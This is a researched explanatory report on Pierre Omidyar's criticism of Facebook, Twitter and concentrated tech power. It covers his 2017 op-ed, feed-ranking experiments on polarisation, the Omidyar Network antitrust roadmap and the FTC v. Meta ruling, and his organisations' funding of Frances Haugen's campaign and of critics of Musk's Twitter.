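# Pierre Omidyar's criticism of Facebook, Twitter and concentrated technology power

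## Omidyar's 2017 argument that social media endangers democracy

Pierre Omidyar is a French-born Iranian-American software engineer who founded the online auction site eBay in 1995. Its stock market listing in 1998 made him a billionaire at 31. He and his wife Pam have since given and invested money through a family of organisations known collectively as The Omidyar Group. The relevant ones are Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm the couple founded in 2004; Democracy Fund, a bipartisan US foundation that Omidyar established, which has made grants since 2011; and Luminate, a global philanthropy for technology and democracy established in 2018.

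It is hard to tell how far any of these bodies speaks for Omidyar himself. According to The Omidyar Group's *Who We Are*, each organisation has independent leadership and its own board, and the Omidyars no longer take part in daily operations. This is the group's own description of its current arrangement, so it is weak evidence about 2017. It is safest to treat a paper by Omidyar Network's staff as evidence of his views only if he put his name to it, and otherwise just as evidence of what he funds.

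Omidyar committed money to this subject before he published an article on it. *Ebay Founder Pierre Omidyar Pledges $100 Million to Fight ‘Fake News’* (Farber, 2017) reports that he made the pledge in April 2017 to fight "fake news" and hate speech. Omidyar Network was to give the first $4.5 million to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the group behind the Panama Papers. The Anti-Defamation League, which fights antisemitism, would get money for a Silicon Valley centre against online hate, and the Latin American Alliance for Civic Technology would get $2.9 million. Only the grant to the League dealt much with the platforms directly. The rest was for investigative reporting and civic engagement, so the spending covered more than the "fake news" in the headline.

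### The op-ed

On 9 October 2017 The Washington Post published Omidyar's op-ed "6 ways social media has become a direct threat to democracy", probably the fullest statement of the case under his own name. He wrote that although the technology helps bring people together, "the monetization and manipulation of information is swiftly tearing us apart" (quoted in MediaPost's *Are Social Giants Killing Democracy?*). He pointed to foreign interference in elections and to campaigns designed to confuse and divide, and said the groups behind them had found "generous hosts" in social media.

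The phrase about hosts suggests that Omidyar thought the platforms' everyday business of monetization made room for manipulation, mostly by outsiders, which is a stronger charge than negligence.

Omidyar's proposed remedy was comparatively mild. Online commerce, his own industry, had needed new regulations and policies as it grew, and he wrote that social media companies should now "help lead the development and enforcement of clear industry safeguards". His colleague Tom Glaisyer quoted these lines in Democracy Fund's *Is Social Media a Threat to Democracy?* (2017). In a signed note published the same day under the same title, *Is Social Media a Threat to Democracy?* (2017), Omidyar extended this responsibility to government and civil society. He also softened his diagnosis a little, writing only that the monetization and manipulation of information "threatens to tear us apart".

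### From attention to advertising

The detail is in a paper that the op-ed introduced. Deb, Donohue and Glaisyer (2017), in *Is Social Media a Threat to Democracy?*, set out six problems. Anamitra Deb and Stacy Donohue worked for Omidyar Network and Glaisyer for Democracy Fund. Omidyar did not write it, but he recommended it to readers under his own name, which puts it closer to him than most of what his organisations publish. The six, with some of the evidence the authors offered, are:

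- Echo chambers. Feeds full of agreeable material entrench people's views and make them more extreme.
- False information, whether people spread it by mistake or on purpose. The Macedonian town of Veles, population 55,000, was home to at least 100 pro-Trump websites, many of them full of invented stories, and Google's automated advertising system paid the owners for the traffic.
- Popularity that passes for legitimacy. Posts and search terms rise because many people click on them, and readers then take the high position as a sign of credibility.
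- Political capture. Leaders and governments use bots and paid commenters to fake support or drown out critics; one estimate put bots at 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts.
- Personal data and targeted messages, including "dark ads" that nobody but the recipient sees. The 2016 Trump campaign measured responses to 40,000 to 50,000 ad variants a day.
- Hate speech and harassment, which push women and minorities out of public debate. A Myanmar organisation found that Facebook removed only 10% of the posts it had reported as hate speech.

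The attention-based business model connects the items on the list. The paper summarizes this model as "capture attention, then monetize it through advertising". A platform offers its service for free and records what people read, click and share. Its ranking system uses this record to predict what will interest each person next, and puts the posts that fit the prediction at the top. People then stay longer, which gives the company more attention to sell and more data to improve its predictions. The company uses the same profile to select each person's advertisements, and a political campaign can buy access to it as easily as a commercial advertiser can.

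On this account, false news earns money for as long as it keeps people on the site, so it is not a malfunction. Google and Facebook took 85 cents of every new dollar spent on US digital advertising in the first quarter of 2016, and Deb and colleagues argued that newspapers were losing the revenue that pays for reporting. The two companies' dominance later drew criticism in its own right.

The paper's best illustration comes from the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman. In August 2014, protests in Ferguson, Missouri, after a police officer shot dead Michael Brown, a Black teenager, competed for space on American screens with the ice-bucket challenge, in which people filmed themselves under a bucket of iced water to raise money for research on the nerve disease ALS. If a white Facebook user's friends are mostly white, few of them share stories about Ferguson. (One survey cited in the paper found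 that 75% of white Americans had entirely white social networks.) Facebook's ranking system predicts from the low number of shares that the story will not spread, and places it lower. Fewer people then see it and share it, which makes the prediction come true. Ice-bucket videos spread because each one collects quick reactions and prompts more videos. This can happen without anyone at Facebook holding a view about policing. Because the user never sees the Ferguson story, he doesn't know he missed it, and Facebook can't learn whether he would have read it.

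The Ferguson example is a convincing account of a mechanism but thin evidence for it, since nobody measured how many Ferguson posts the ranking held back. Deb and colleagues set the example beside a trade-press headline, "Facebook is for ice buckets, Twitter is for Ferguson". The contrast is suggestive because Twitter introduced a ranking algorithm only in 2016, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) mention in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. But Facebook was also built around mutual friendships, while on Twitter anyone could follow a stranger, so the comparison cannot show whether the ranking or the pattern of connections made the difference. Deb and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, where they ask whether the fault lies in the platforms' editorial choices or in designs that respond to readers' own preferences and prejudices.

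### What the paper asked for

Most of the proposals were changes the companies could make themselves: changing their algorithms, adequately funding moderation and user complaint systems, following industry standards, working with fact-checkers, and letting researchers see who was targeting whom with dark ads. The paper was cautious about legislation. It called for all sides to discuss public policy, partly because of the risk that governments acting alone would restrict debate further.

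If selling attention causes the harm, a company that reforms itself gives up income. They recognised this conflict, asking how far self-regulation could go against the revenue model and quoting the law professor Tim Wu's view that Facebook and Twitter lacked a serious financial incentive to act. Their model for long-term change was the campaign against smoking. That fits poorly with self-regulation, since they cited the tobacco industry in another footnote as practised at denying unwelcome findings. They did not propose breaking up the companies.

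The authors also left out, by their own account, the effects on individual psychology, such as depression and addiction. These have since drawn a lot of public attention, and the evidence on Facebook is modest. In *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, researchers who paid people to leave Facebook during the 2022 French presidential election pooled their result with earlier studies of the same kind. Leaving raised well-being by 0.05 standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread; 0.05 is a very small shift, though here a statistically reliable one.)

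### Do feeds polarise people?

In 2017 hardly anyone outside the companies could test the echo-chamber claim on real feeds. Several teams have since done so, and their results support parts of the paper and weaken others.

The largest effort was a set of experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, run by academics working with Meta's own researchers. One of the resulting papers, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), first measured what American adults saw on Facebook. The median user got 50.4% of posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics and 14.7% from the opposing side. About a fifth of users, or more than 40 million of the 231 million monthly users, got more than three-quarters of their posts from their own side. Feeds therefore do lean toward users' own politics, but echo chambers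 are the exception. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw.

In the experiment, the researchers ranked like-minded sources lower for three months in the feeds of a randomly chosen half of 23,377 volunteers. The like-minded share of those feeds fell to 36.2%, compared with 53.7% for the other volunteers. Uncivil posts and posts from repeat spreaders of misinformation also fell. The researchers found no change in attitudes. On eight measures, including extremity of views, belief in false claims and affective polarisation (how much people dislike supporters of the other party), they could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. People who saw fewer like-minded posts also became more likely to react to the ones that remained. The researchers suggested that a feed may reflect people's identity more than it forms their opinions, which is one answer to the question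 in Deb and colleagues' footnote.

Meta's involvement is a reason for suspicion. The academics took no money from the company, had the final say on the analysis and registered their plan in advance, and Meta could not block publication. However, the academics relied on Facebook's own classifiers to sort users into liberals and conservatives.

Other experiments in the same project had the same result. Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one. This changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the services, but it did not change their attitudes. Removing reshared posts or political advertisements had no detectable effect on attitudes either. The advertising result bears on the paper's fifth problem as much as its first.

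Taken alone, the Meta experiments would seriously weaken the echo-chamber argument, but they tested switching an algorithm off after years of use, which is different from never having had it on. Gauthier and colleagues tested switching in both directions on X in the summer of 2023, when users could still choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. They paid 4,965 active American users to spend seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. Among people who had been using the ranked feed, moving to the chronological one changed no political attitudes, as on Meta's platforms. Among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, turning on the ranking shifted views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

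The asymmetry probably arose because people began to follow conservative activists whom the algorithm had shown them, and those accounts stay in a person's feed after the ranking is turned off. However, only a minority of people actively choose a chronological feed, and they may respond differently in ways the team could not observe.

This is good evidence that ranking can change people's opinions. It is poor evidence for the particular claim that Omidyar and the paper made, because affective polarisation, or how people feel about the other party, did not change.

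Hostility in the posts themselves does seem to change that dislike. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a preprint that Science published in 2025, reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. A language model scored political posts on eight markers of contempt for opponents or for democratic rules, and flagged any post with at least four. About a tenth of an ordinary feed qualified. For one group, a browser extension pushed the flagged posts far down the page, and a week later this group rated the other party's supporters 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than a control group did. Another group saw more of these posts than its own control group, and its ratings were 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise (the first could be anything from 0.15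 to 4.06 degrees), but they are similar in size and opposite in direction, which is reassuring. The participants were all partisans who read X on a computer, and the final survey came the day after the experiment ended.

A larger and longer test had a similar result. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative feed rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election, with 9,386 participants including a control group. Averaged over all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. That gap has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. Part of the narrowing came from people feeling less warmth towards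 their own party. Support for partisan violence, empathy with opponents and knowledge of the news did not change.

An effect of 0.027 is well within the range that Nyhan and colleagues could not rule out for their measures as a group. But their test of affective polarisation would probably have detected an effect that size, so statistical power alone does not explain the difference. The better explanation is that Nyhan and colleagues changed whose posts people saw, while Piccardi and colleagues changed what the posts expressed. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the two rankings that clearly worked on their own were one that demoted insults and outrage while promoting constructive posts, and one that added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum. The second result gives some support to the paper's worry about journalism, because X's own algorithm does the reverse. Gauthier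 and colleagues found that posts from news organisations were 58% less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

For the first problem in their paper, Deb and colleagues blamed agreement, probably wrongly, since later evidence points to hostility. The feedback loop may even work through disagreement. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* describes Democrats who reply to posts they object to, after which the algorithm treats each reply as interest and shows them more of the same. The researchers have not yet tested this causally. If it holds, a person can be stuck in a feedback loop without being in an echo chamber.

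### Does division pay?

The claim about the business model combines two propositions, that ranking by predicted engagement sells attention and that division sells attention. The first is well supported. Turning on X's algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, and the posts it selected had, on average, nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. There is also direct evidence that this kind of selection favours divisive material. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter users how they felt after reading individual tweets, and tweets from the engagement-ranked timeline left them with a worse opinion of the other side.

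But removing the divisive material barely changed how much people used the platforms. Piccardi and colleagues detected no significant change in time spent on X or in likes and reposts, and hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones. Across Stray and colleagues' five rankings, people spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook, 12 seconds less on Reddit and 19 seconds *more* on X. Even a small percentage of Facebook's revenue is a lot of money, so the incentive that worried Wu remains. Still, if these figures hold, the companies could afford much of what the paper called for in 2017. That makes the paper's reliance on self-regulation look less naive economically and weakens the idea that the business model left the companies no choice. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, gave a compatible interpretation of the X results in Science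 Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), saying that the platform optimises for attention and that political effects can follow as a by-product.

All of these experiments changed the feeds of only a tiny fraction of users, while politicians, newsrooms and activists kept writing for the usual algorithm. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, the people who write posts would have reason to write differently, but no one has measured what effect that would have. Stray and colleagues expect a larger benefit in that case, and also if the change reached phones, where most people read social media but where their extension did not work. They may well be right, but this is a prediction. Studies of three or six months also can't show what a decade of use has already done to someone.

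The feed experiments all took place in the United States. For some of the gravest harms in their paper, Deb and colleagues drew examples from Myanmar, South Sudan and the Philippines, where the worry was about incitement, state propaganda and killings. Researchers can learn almost nothing about those harms from a two-degree change on a feeling thermometer.

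## The antitrust case against Facebook and other dominant platforms

In 2017 Omidyar's organisations mostly asked social media companies to reform themselves. By February 2020 Omidyar Network had lost faith in that approach. Its position paper *Unchecked Power* (2020) blamed self-regulation for growing harm to people, political debate and entrepreneurship, and called for public oversight and new laws. Anamitra Deb, who had helped write the 2017 paper, introduced the new one in a post with a colleague, Gus Rossi. Neither the paper nor the post quotes Omidyar.

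### Dominance as the root of the other harms

Most of the harms in the 2020 paper were familiar from 2017: disinformation, attacks on vulnerable groups, surveillance and weakened journalism. Omidyar Network now gave a new explanation, writing that these effects "are rooted in the leading technology platforms' unchecked exercise of power". Normally, a company that treats its users badly risks losing them to a rival or facing action from a regulator. On this view, the largest platforms had little to fear from either, and could write their own rules, then spend money on lobbying, public relations and acquisitions to protect their position.

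The paper traces this power to data and network effects. Each person who joins a social network makes it more useful to that person's friends, so even a newcomer with a better product is at a disadvantage because nobody is on it yet. The established platform also has far more data on users' behaviour than a newcomer can collect. Some platforms are also infrastructure. A developer who wants to reach smartphone users generally has to go through Apple's or Google's app store, on that company's terms.

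"Root" is probably too strong a word. Omidyar Network conceded that business incentives, lax regulation and outdated rules on content and privacy also played a part, and it gave no evidence for ranking dominance above them. (Its examples of dominant companies include Amazon but not eBay.)

The paper recommended privacy laws that limit what companies collect and antitrust suits that could reverse past mergers. It also called for interoperability, which would let someone on a new network communicate with friends on Facebook, and a right for users to take their data elsewhere. Its other suggestions were taxes on harmful revenue models, better training for judges and politicians, permanent public oversight, and a rethink of share structures that deny ordinary shareholders a vote.

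The measures are meant to be combined because each could backfire alone. If a government broke up Facebook without a strict privacy law, the successor companies might compete by watching their users even more closely, which the paper called a "race to the bottom". A privacy law without interoperability could entrench the dominant companies.

### The roadmap

In June 2020 Omidyar Network put the argument in legal terms by publishing *Roadmap for an Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (Scott Morton and Dinielli, 2020), which set out how US enforcers might prove that Facebook was an illegal monopoly. Fiona Scott Morton, a Yale economist, had been chief economist of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, and David Dinielli was a senior adviser at Omidyar Network. They left Facebook's editorial policies aside, so their case did not depend on which posts were considered harmful. They argued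 that real competition would have forced Facebook to offer a better service.

US law allows a company to be a monopoly, but Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids it to gain or keep monopoly power by means other than outcompeting its rivals. An enforcer therefore usually starts by defining the market, meaning the set of services people could reasonably switch to. Scott Morton and Dinielli took their definition largely from an interim report by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority. People use Facebook to keep up with people they know, and the service relies on a "social graph", a map of who is connected to whom. The definition excludes YouTube because people use it mainly to watch entertainment and how-to videos, often from strangers. Under this definition, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp together had 75% of the time users spent as of June 2019, and no rival had captured more than 5%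 of the market in a decade.

In their account, Facebook competed against MySpace, Friendster and Orkut partly by telling users that it would not harvest their data. As it grew, it quietly began to do so, including through plug-ins that it persuaded publishers to install on their sites. Meanwhile, the market "tipped" because posting on two networks is a nuisance, and the smaller networks lost their appeal once enough people had settled on Facebook. By this reasoning, the deception mattered most while people were still choosing a network.

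Scott Morton and Dinielli argued that Facebook then protected its position by buying potential rivals and cutting off outside apps that began to compete with it. They thought its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, both at significant premiums, looked designed more to remove threats than to gain efficiencies.

Because Facebook charges its users nothing, a monopoly there cannot show up as a higher monetary price. The authors relied on the "quality-adjusted price", which rises when a free service gets worse or takes more personal data for the same features. A rival could undercut Facebook by collecting less data, or even by paying people for it, but only if users could see how much Facebook was taking. British surveys suggested some demand for such a rival. Only 15% of people were happy for companies to use their data to show them more relevant advertising, and 9% trusted social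 media platforms with their data.

"Roadmap for an Antitrust Case Against Facebook" included no original factual investigation, and it acknowledged that different facts in the United States would change its analysis. *An Analysis of the "Roadmap for an Antitrust Case Against Facebook"* objected that the Roadmap's evidence of market power was equally consistent with vigorous competition through innovation. That objection is fair for market share, since a company with the best product would also have a high share. It is less persuasive for Instagram and WhatsApp, because Facebook bought those rivals instead of outcompeting them.

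Public Knowledge, a campaign group, urged federal and state enforcers to consider the paper. Its endorsement was hardly independent, because its staff had helped with the research and Omidyar Network funded both the group and Scott Morton's antitrust project at Yale. The press had already reported in August 2019 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating Facebook's acquisitions, so the paper did not start the government's case. Scott Morton and Dinielli also wrote a companion paper on Google's advertising business, and Omidyar Network published another on Google's search engine.

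### The ruling for Meta

The FTC sued Facebook at the end of 2020 on a theory similar to the roadmap's. It alleged that Facebook had held a monopoly in "personal social networking" since 2011 and had kept it by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. The agency had approved both purchases at the time. In November 2025, after a trial of more than six weeks, Judge James Boasberg ruled for the company, by then called Meta.

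The case depended on which apps were in the same market as Facebook. The FTC counted Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small service called MeWe. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the market also included TikTok and YouTube. Americans now spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at content from friends. They mostly watched videos, and the short videos from strangers that Meta's algorithms recommended were almost indistinguishable from TikTok's.

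Boasberg put most weight on what people do when they use Meta's apps less. The economist John List, an expert witness for Meta, tracked the phones of 6,000 people and paid a randomly chosen group $4 for each hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. Those people cut their use by about two-thirds. To see which apps gained more than their usual share of the freed time, List divided each app's share of that time by its share of the person's time before the experiment, so a ratio above 1 meant a disproportionate gain. Among people paid to use Facebook less, the ratio was 4 for Instagram, 2.7 for TikTok, 2.1 for YouTube and 1.9 for Snapchat. TikTok and YouTube, which the FTC had left out of its market definition, therefore scored higher than Snapchat, which it had included.

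India's 2020 ban on TikTok provided a longer test. Nine months later, Indians were spending over 60% more time on Facebook. List compared India with a weighted average of other countries, in which Facebook use had not changed.

Meta had about 30% of the time people spent in the market if TikTok and YouTube were included. The FTC's own expert calculated that Meta's share was 54% without YouTube. Boasberg quoted an appeals court's observation that the Supreme Court had never found monopoly power at a share below 75%. The roadmap's figure would just have reached that level, but it counted WhatsApp, which both sides at trial agreed was not part of the market.

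The FTC also failed to show that the quality-adjusted price had risen. Meta had increased the number of advertisements, but users who saw none spent only 7% more time on Facebook, and fewer than 0.01% of European users paid for the ad-free version. Boasberg did not believe that anyone would prefer the apps of ten years earlier. But Scott Morton and Dinielli had asked how good the apps would be if Meta had stronger rivals, which that comparison doesn't show. Boasberg acknowledged that they might be better still, but held that the FTC first had to prove a monopoly. The FTC's arguments about declining quality concerned advertisements, users' opinion of the company and neglect of friends' posts. They did not cover data collection, which was central to the roadmap, so that part of the theory remains largely untested.

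Boasberg also held that the FTC had to prove a present monopoly, because the statute behind the suit permits an injunction against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. He accepted that personal social networking may have been a separate market in 2020, or when Facebook made the purchases. His ruling therefore undercuts the roadmap as a basis for action in 2025, but it does not refute the paper's description of Facebook in 2020.

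### Is TikTok really a substitute?

The main economic objection to the case is that attention is scarce and every app competes for it. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Time Based Competition Defines Digital Markets*, a research brief on List's experiment, argues that TikTok and YouTube are strong substitutes for Facebook because they demand the same kind of focused attention, even though people use them for different purposes. Carlton, List and colleagues (2026) add in *FTC v. Meta* that the agency's market definition excluded some closer substitutes than others it included. They also simulated a separation of Meta's apps and found no support for the claim that the acquisitions had led to more advertising. These arguments come from Meta's own experts, though the India result in particular is hard to dismiss for that reason.

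The best-known reply concerns a 1956 case in which the Supreme Court found that du Pont had no monopoly in cellophane because buyers would switch to other wrappings if its price rose. But a monopolist raises its price until any further increase would lose too many customers, so customers at that point are always close to switching. To see whether a monopoly exists, one has to ask what they would do at the competitive price. Economists call judging by the current price instead the "Cellophane fallacy".

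The law firm Constantine Cannon (2026) filed a brief on behalf of six economists, including Steven Salop of Georgetown and Nancy Rose of MIT, who accuse Boasberg of repeating that error. In *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal* (2026), they argue that he measured switching after Meta had already gained its power. They interpret the 7% figure in the opposite way. If removing every advertisement attracts so little extra use, Meta loses little by keeping them, which is consistent with monopoly. They also argue that one market can exist within another, as light beer can within beer, so competition over short videos does not rule out a monopoly in keeping up with friends.

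Clement Mulock makes a simpler objection in ProMarket, that diverted time is not the same as substitution. Someone who is paid to stay off Facebook may watch YouTube to pass the time without finding another way to see his cousin's photographs. List's ratios show that the extra viewing was more than habit, but not which need it met.

Boasberg had considered the Cellophane fallacy and replied that it could not change which apps were the closest substitutes, or explain why people moved to Meta's apps when TikTok disappeared. He was right on both points, but the closest substitute may still not be close enough to limit Meta's power. He acknowledged that no evidence directly measured whether people would leave if Meta made its apps slightly worse, and four dollars an hour is a much larger incentive to leave than a slight drop in quality. The FTC offered no measurements of substitution. There is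 strong evidence that TikTok competes for most of what Meta now sells, but only weak evidence on whether Meta has power over people who mainly want their friends' posts.

The Federal Trade Commission announced its appeal in January 2026. Its opening argument was that the judge should have asked whether Meta was a monopoly when the agency sued, according to Koenig's *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing* (2026). Winning that point might not be enough, because TikTok already had 93 million monthly American users in September 2020, compared with more than 170 million in 2025. A different group of economists supported Meta in August, according to MLex's *Economists back Meta on appeal against US FTC monopolization claims* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief for Meta on 27 August, when the appeals court had not yet scheduled oral argument. MediaPost's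 *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the agency was still seeking reinstatement of the case in October.

### The rulings against Google

The government did better against Google. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Platformer's *Google has a search monopoly, judge rules* reports that he put its share of general search at 89.2% and found that it charged advertisers more than it could have in a competitive market. In April 2025 a federal court in Virginia held that Google had also monopolised markets for advertising on the open web. The search case had two advantages over the one against Meta. Google's market share was far above the level at which courts hesitate to find a monopoly, and its advertisers paid money, so Mehta could find monopoly pricing without judging the quality of a free product.

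Omidyar Network applauded the search ruling and, in the same statement, mentioned its 2020 roadmap for such a case, though this is not evidence that the paper influenced the Justice Department. In 2025 Omidyar Network welcomed the advertising ruling as "another decisive step" towards a more open internet.

Omidyar Network was much less happy with the remedy in the search case. In September 2025 Mehta barred Google from making exclusive deals for its search engine and some other products but, as PBS's *Judge orders search shakeup in Google monopoly case* reports, he did not ban its multibillion-dollar distribution payments. According to the Washington Examiner's *Judge’s Google antitrust ruling singes but doesn’t burn search giant*, he also ordered Google to share some search data with competitors but declined to make it sell the Chrome browser or the Android operating system. Mike Kubzansky,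 Omidyar Network's chief executive, objected that the judge had treated possible competition from AI as a reason for leniency, and predicted that the weaker remedy would strengthen Google as AI develops. Both sides appealed, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that they jointly sought oral argument as soon as 9 December 2026.

### Would more competition have reduced the harm?

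Apart from the legal result, evidence from the Meta trial fits poorly with Omidyar Network's idea that dominance is the root of the other harms. When TikTok began to take Meta's users, Meta copied it by adding short recommended videos, called Reels, to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. In Meta's own experiment, people who had Reels spent almost 50% more time on Instagram than people who did not. Competition thus made Meta better at holding attention, which was where the trouble began in the 2017 account. Nobody at the trial measured whether the new feeds were more divisive or less truthful.

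It fits rather well with the 2020 paper's warning about a race to the bottom. TikTok challenged Meta in a country that had neither the comprehensive federal privacy law that Omidyar Network considered necessary nor a requirement that social networks be interoperable. The paper's recommended combination of remedies might have led to a different kind of competition, but the United States has not tried that combination.

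## Funding a whistleblower and critics of Musk's Twitter

The government's case against Meta took almost five years to reach a judgment. Omidyar's organisations also funded faster ways to pressure platforms. They supported a former Facebook employee who had leaked company documents, and they gave grants to groups that urged advertisers to abandon Twitter.

### Frances Haugen

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave The Wall Street Journal internal documents about misinformation, the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 and psychological harm to younger users. The newspaper began publishing its stories in September 2021, and in early October she told a Senate panel that Facebook put profit ahead of public safety. Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit that represents whistleblowers, provided her lawyers. The nonprofit also filed her disclosures with the Securities and Exchange Commission,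 alleging that Facebook had misled investors, as Hendrix (2021) reported in *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC*. Facebook disputed her account, and its director of policy communications objected that she had worked there for less than two years and had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives, according to The Week's *Facebook responds to whistleblower testimony by asking to be regulated*.

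On 20 October Politico reported that Omidyar was helping to pay for the campaign around Haugen. The Hill's *Ebay founder funding Facebook whistleblower* summarises the findings. Omidyar had given Whistleblower Aid $150,000 in 2020, and Luminate was running Haugen's press and government relations in Europe. Her American spokesman, Bill Burton, a former aide to Barack Obama, led public affairs for the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group that Omidyar also funded.

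It is unclear which of Omidyar's organisations gave Whistleblower Aid the $150,000. Newser's *Frances Haugen's Fight Has a Billionaire Backer* names Luminate, while LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people and organisations, lists Democracy Fund as a donor to the nonprofit. The money arrived the year before Haugen went public, so it was probably general support rather than payment for her case. Whistleblower Aid was also asking the public for $100,000 and had raised more than $57,000.

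Haugen told The New York Times that she accepted help from Omidyar's groups only for travel and similar expenses. She otherwise lived on her own money, having bought cryptocurrency "at the right time", as Al-Arshani reports in *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says she's supporting herself with crypto she purchased*. Luminate described its support slightly more broadly, as covering her team's travel, logistics and communications. The Times also reported that donors, including groups backed by Omidyar, were paying Burton's firm. Haugen may have meant only the help she took for herself, which would make the accounts compatible, but her remark alone understates Omidyar's role. It is unclear how much Luminate spent on her directly.

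Luminate said that after Haugen went public, it decided to support her to promote "a broad public debate" about her disclosures. It said no other body in The Omidyar Group was supporting her directly. Its wider aim, according to a post quoted in Fast Company's *Meet the tech billionaire behind the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen* (2021), was "making social media and Big Tech platforms more transparent and accountable". On the day Politico's article appeared, Omidyar Network published a post praising technology whistleblowers as part of a system of checks and balances. Both statements came from the organisations, not from Omidyar.

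Omidyar Network was interested in whistleblowers before the Haugen affair. In June 2020 one of its directors, Sarah Drinkwater, argued in *Why we're investing in the rise of the responsible tech worker* that much of the change the industry needed would come from its own employees. Omidyar Network's *The Tech We Want* (February 2021) outlines plans for guides to the law, the press and information security for would-be whistleblowers, and for relief payments to people who lost their jobs after speaking up.

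This history suggests that Omidyar's organisations were ready for someone like Haugen, but not that they recruited her, and there is no sign that they had a hand in the leak. They do seem to have helped with the publicity. Haugen had professional help on two continents. According to TIME, she spent three weeks in Europe, where she addressed the British and European parliaments while lawmakers were finishing new rules for social media. Politico's opening paragraphs, reproduced in RealClearPolicy's *The Tech Billionaire Aiding the Facebook Whistleblower*, call such help an advantage that many corporate whistleblowers lack.

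Omidyar's funding gives little reason to doubt the documents, which were Facebook's own and whose contents didn't depend on who paid for the whistleblower's travel. There is more reason to be careful about the campaign's interpretation of them, since a funded team helped decide which findings lawmakers heard about and how often. Facebook's complaint that she had a limited view of senior decisions is more relevant to that interpretation than Omidyar's money is.

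### What Omidyar has said about Twitter

Omidyar's 2017 op-ed was about social media in general. The journalist Glenn Greenwald (2021) writes in *Pierre Omidyar's Financing of the Facebook "Whistleblower" Campaign Reveals a Great Deal* that Omidyar used Twitter heavily until March 2019, when he stopped posting, and later locked his account. Greenwald co-founded The Intercept, a news site Omidyar funded, and disagreed sharply with him about politics. He recalls that Omidyar's posts between 2015 and 2019 were largely attacks on Donald Trump and warnings about Trump's links to Russia. The last was a retweet of Rick Wilson, a Republican opponent of Trump.

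Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter in April 2022 and completed the purchase that October, so Omidyar's departure cannot have been a protest against him. Omidyar does not appear to have discussed Musk's Twitter in any interview or in later posts on any network, although posts on a locked account would be hard to find. Any claim about his opinion of it therefore rests on indirect evidence, namely what his organisations funded.

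### The grants to Musk's critics

Most of what is known about those grants comes from *Mystery Solved* (2023), an article in the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet. The article calls Omidyar a "left-wing billionaire" in its first line, but its figures come from Omidyar Network's public grant database, and a spokeswoman, Beth Kanter, confirmed the funding of Accountable Tech, the group the article focuses on. The table compares the article's totals with the grants on a later version of Omidyar Network's list, whose newest entry dates from March 2024.

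| Group | What it did about Musk in 2022 | Total in the Free Beacon | Grants on the later list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable Tech | Organised a letter to Twitter's advertisers | $509,500 (2021 and 2022) | $100,000 (Sept 2023), $250,000 (Oct 2023) |
| UltraViolet | Organised the same letter | $50,000 | None |
| Tech Oversight Project | Signed a second letter to advertisers in November | $400,000 | $150,000 (Dec 2023) |
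| Center for American Progress | Signed the November letter | $200,000 | None |
| Open Markets Institute | Asked federal agencies to investigate the purchase | $900,000 | $200,000 (March 2023) |
| Data for Progress | Criticised Musk over his income tax | $365,000 | None |
| Fight for the Future | Its director urged activists to leave Twitter | $95,000 | None |

The Free Beacon's figures for the six groups other than Accountable Tech add up to just over the $2 million it stated, but it did not date those grants. The later list covers only current grants, so it cannot be used to confirm any of the totals.

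Some rows are also less closely connected to Twitter than others. Data for Progress, for example, was complaining about Musk's taxes. The article also counts a $35,000 sponsorship of a media conference because the head of the trade association behind it often criticised Musk. About $1.16 million of the total went to the four groups tied to the letters to advertisers, but those grants may have paid for unrelated work.

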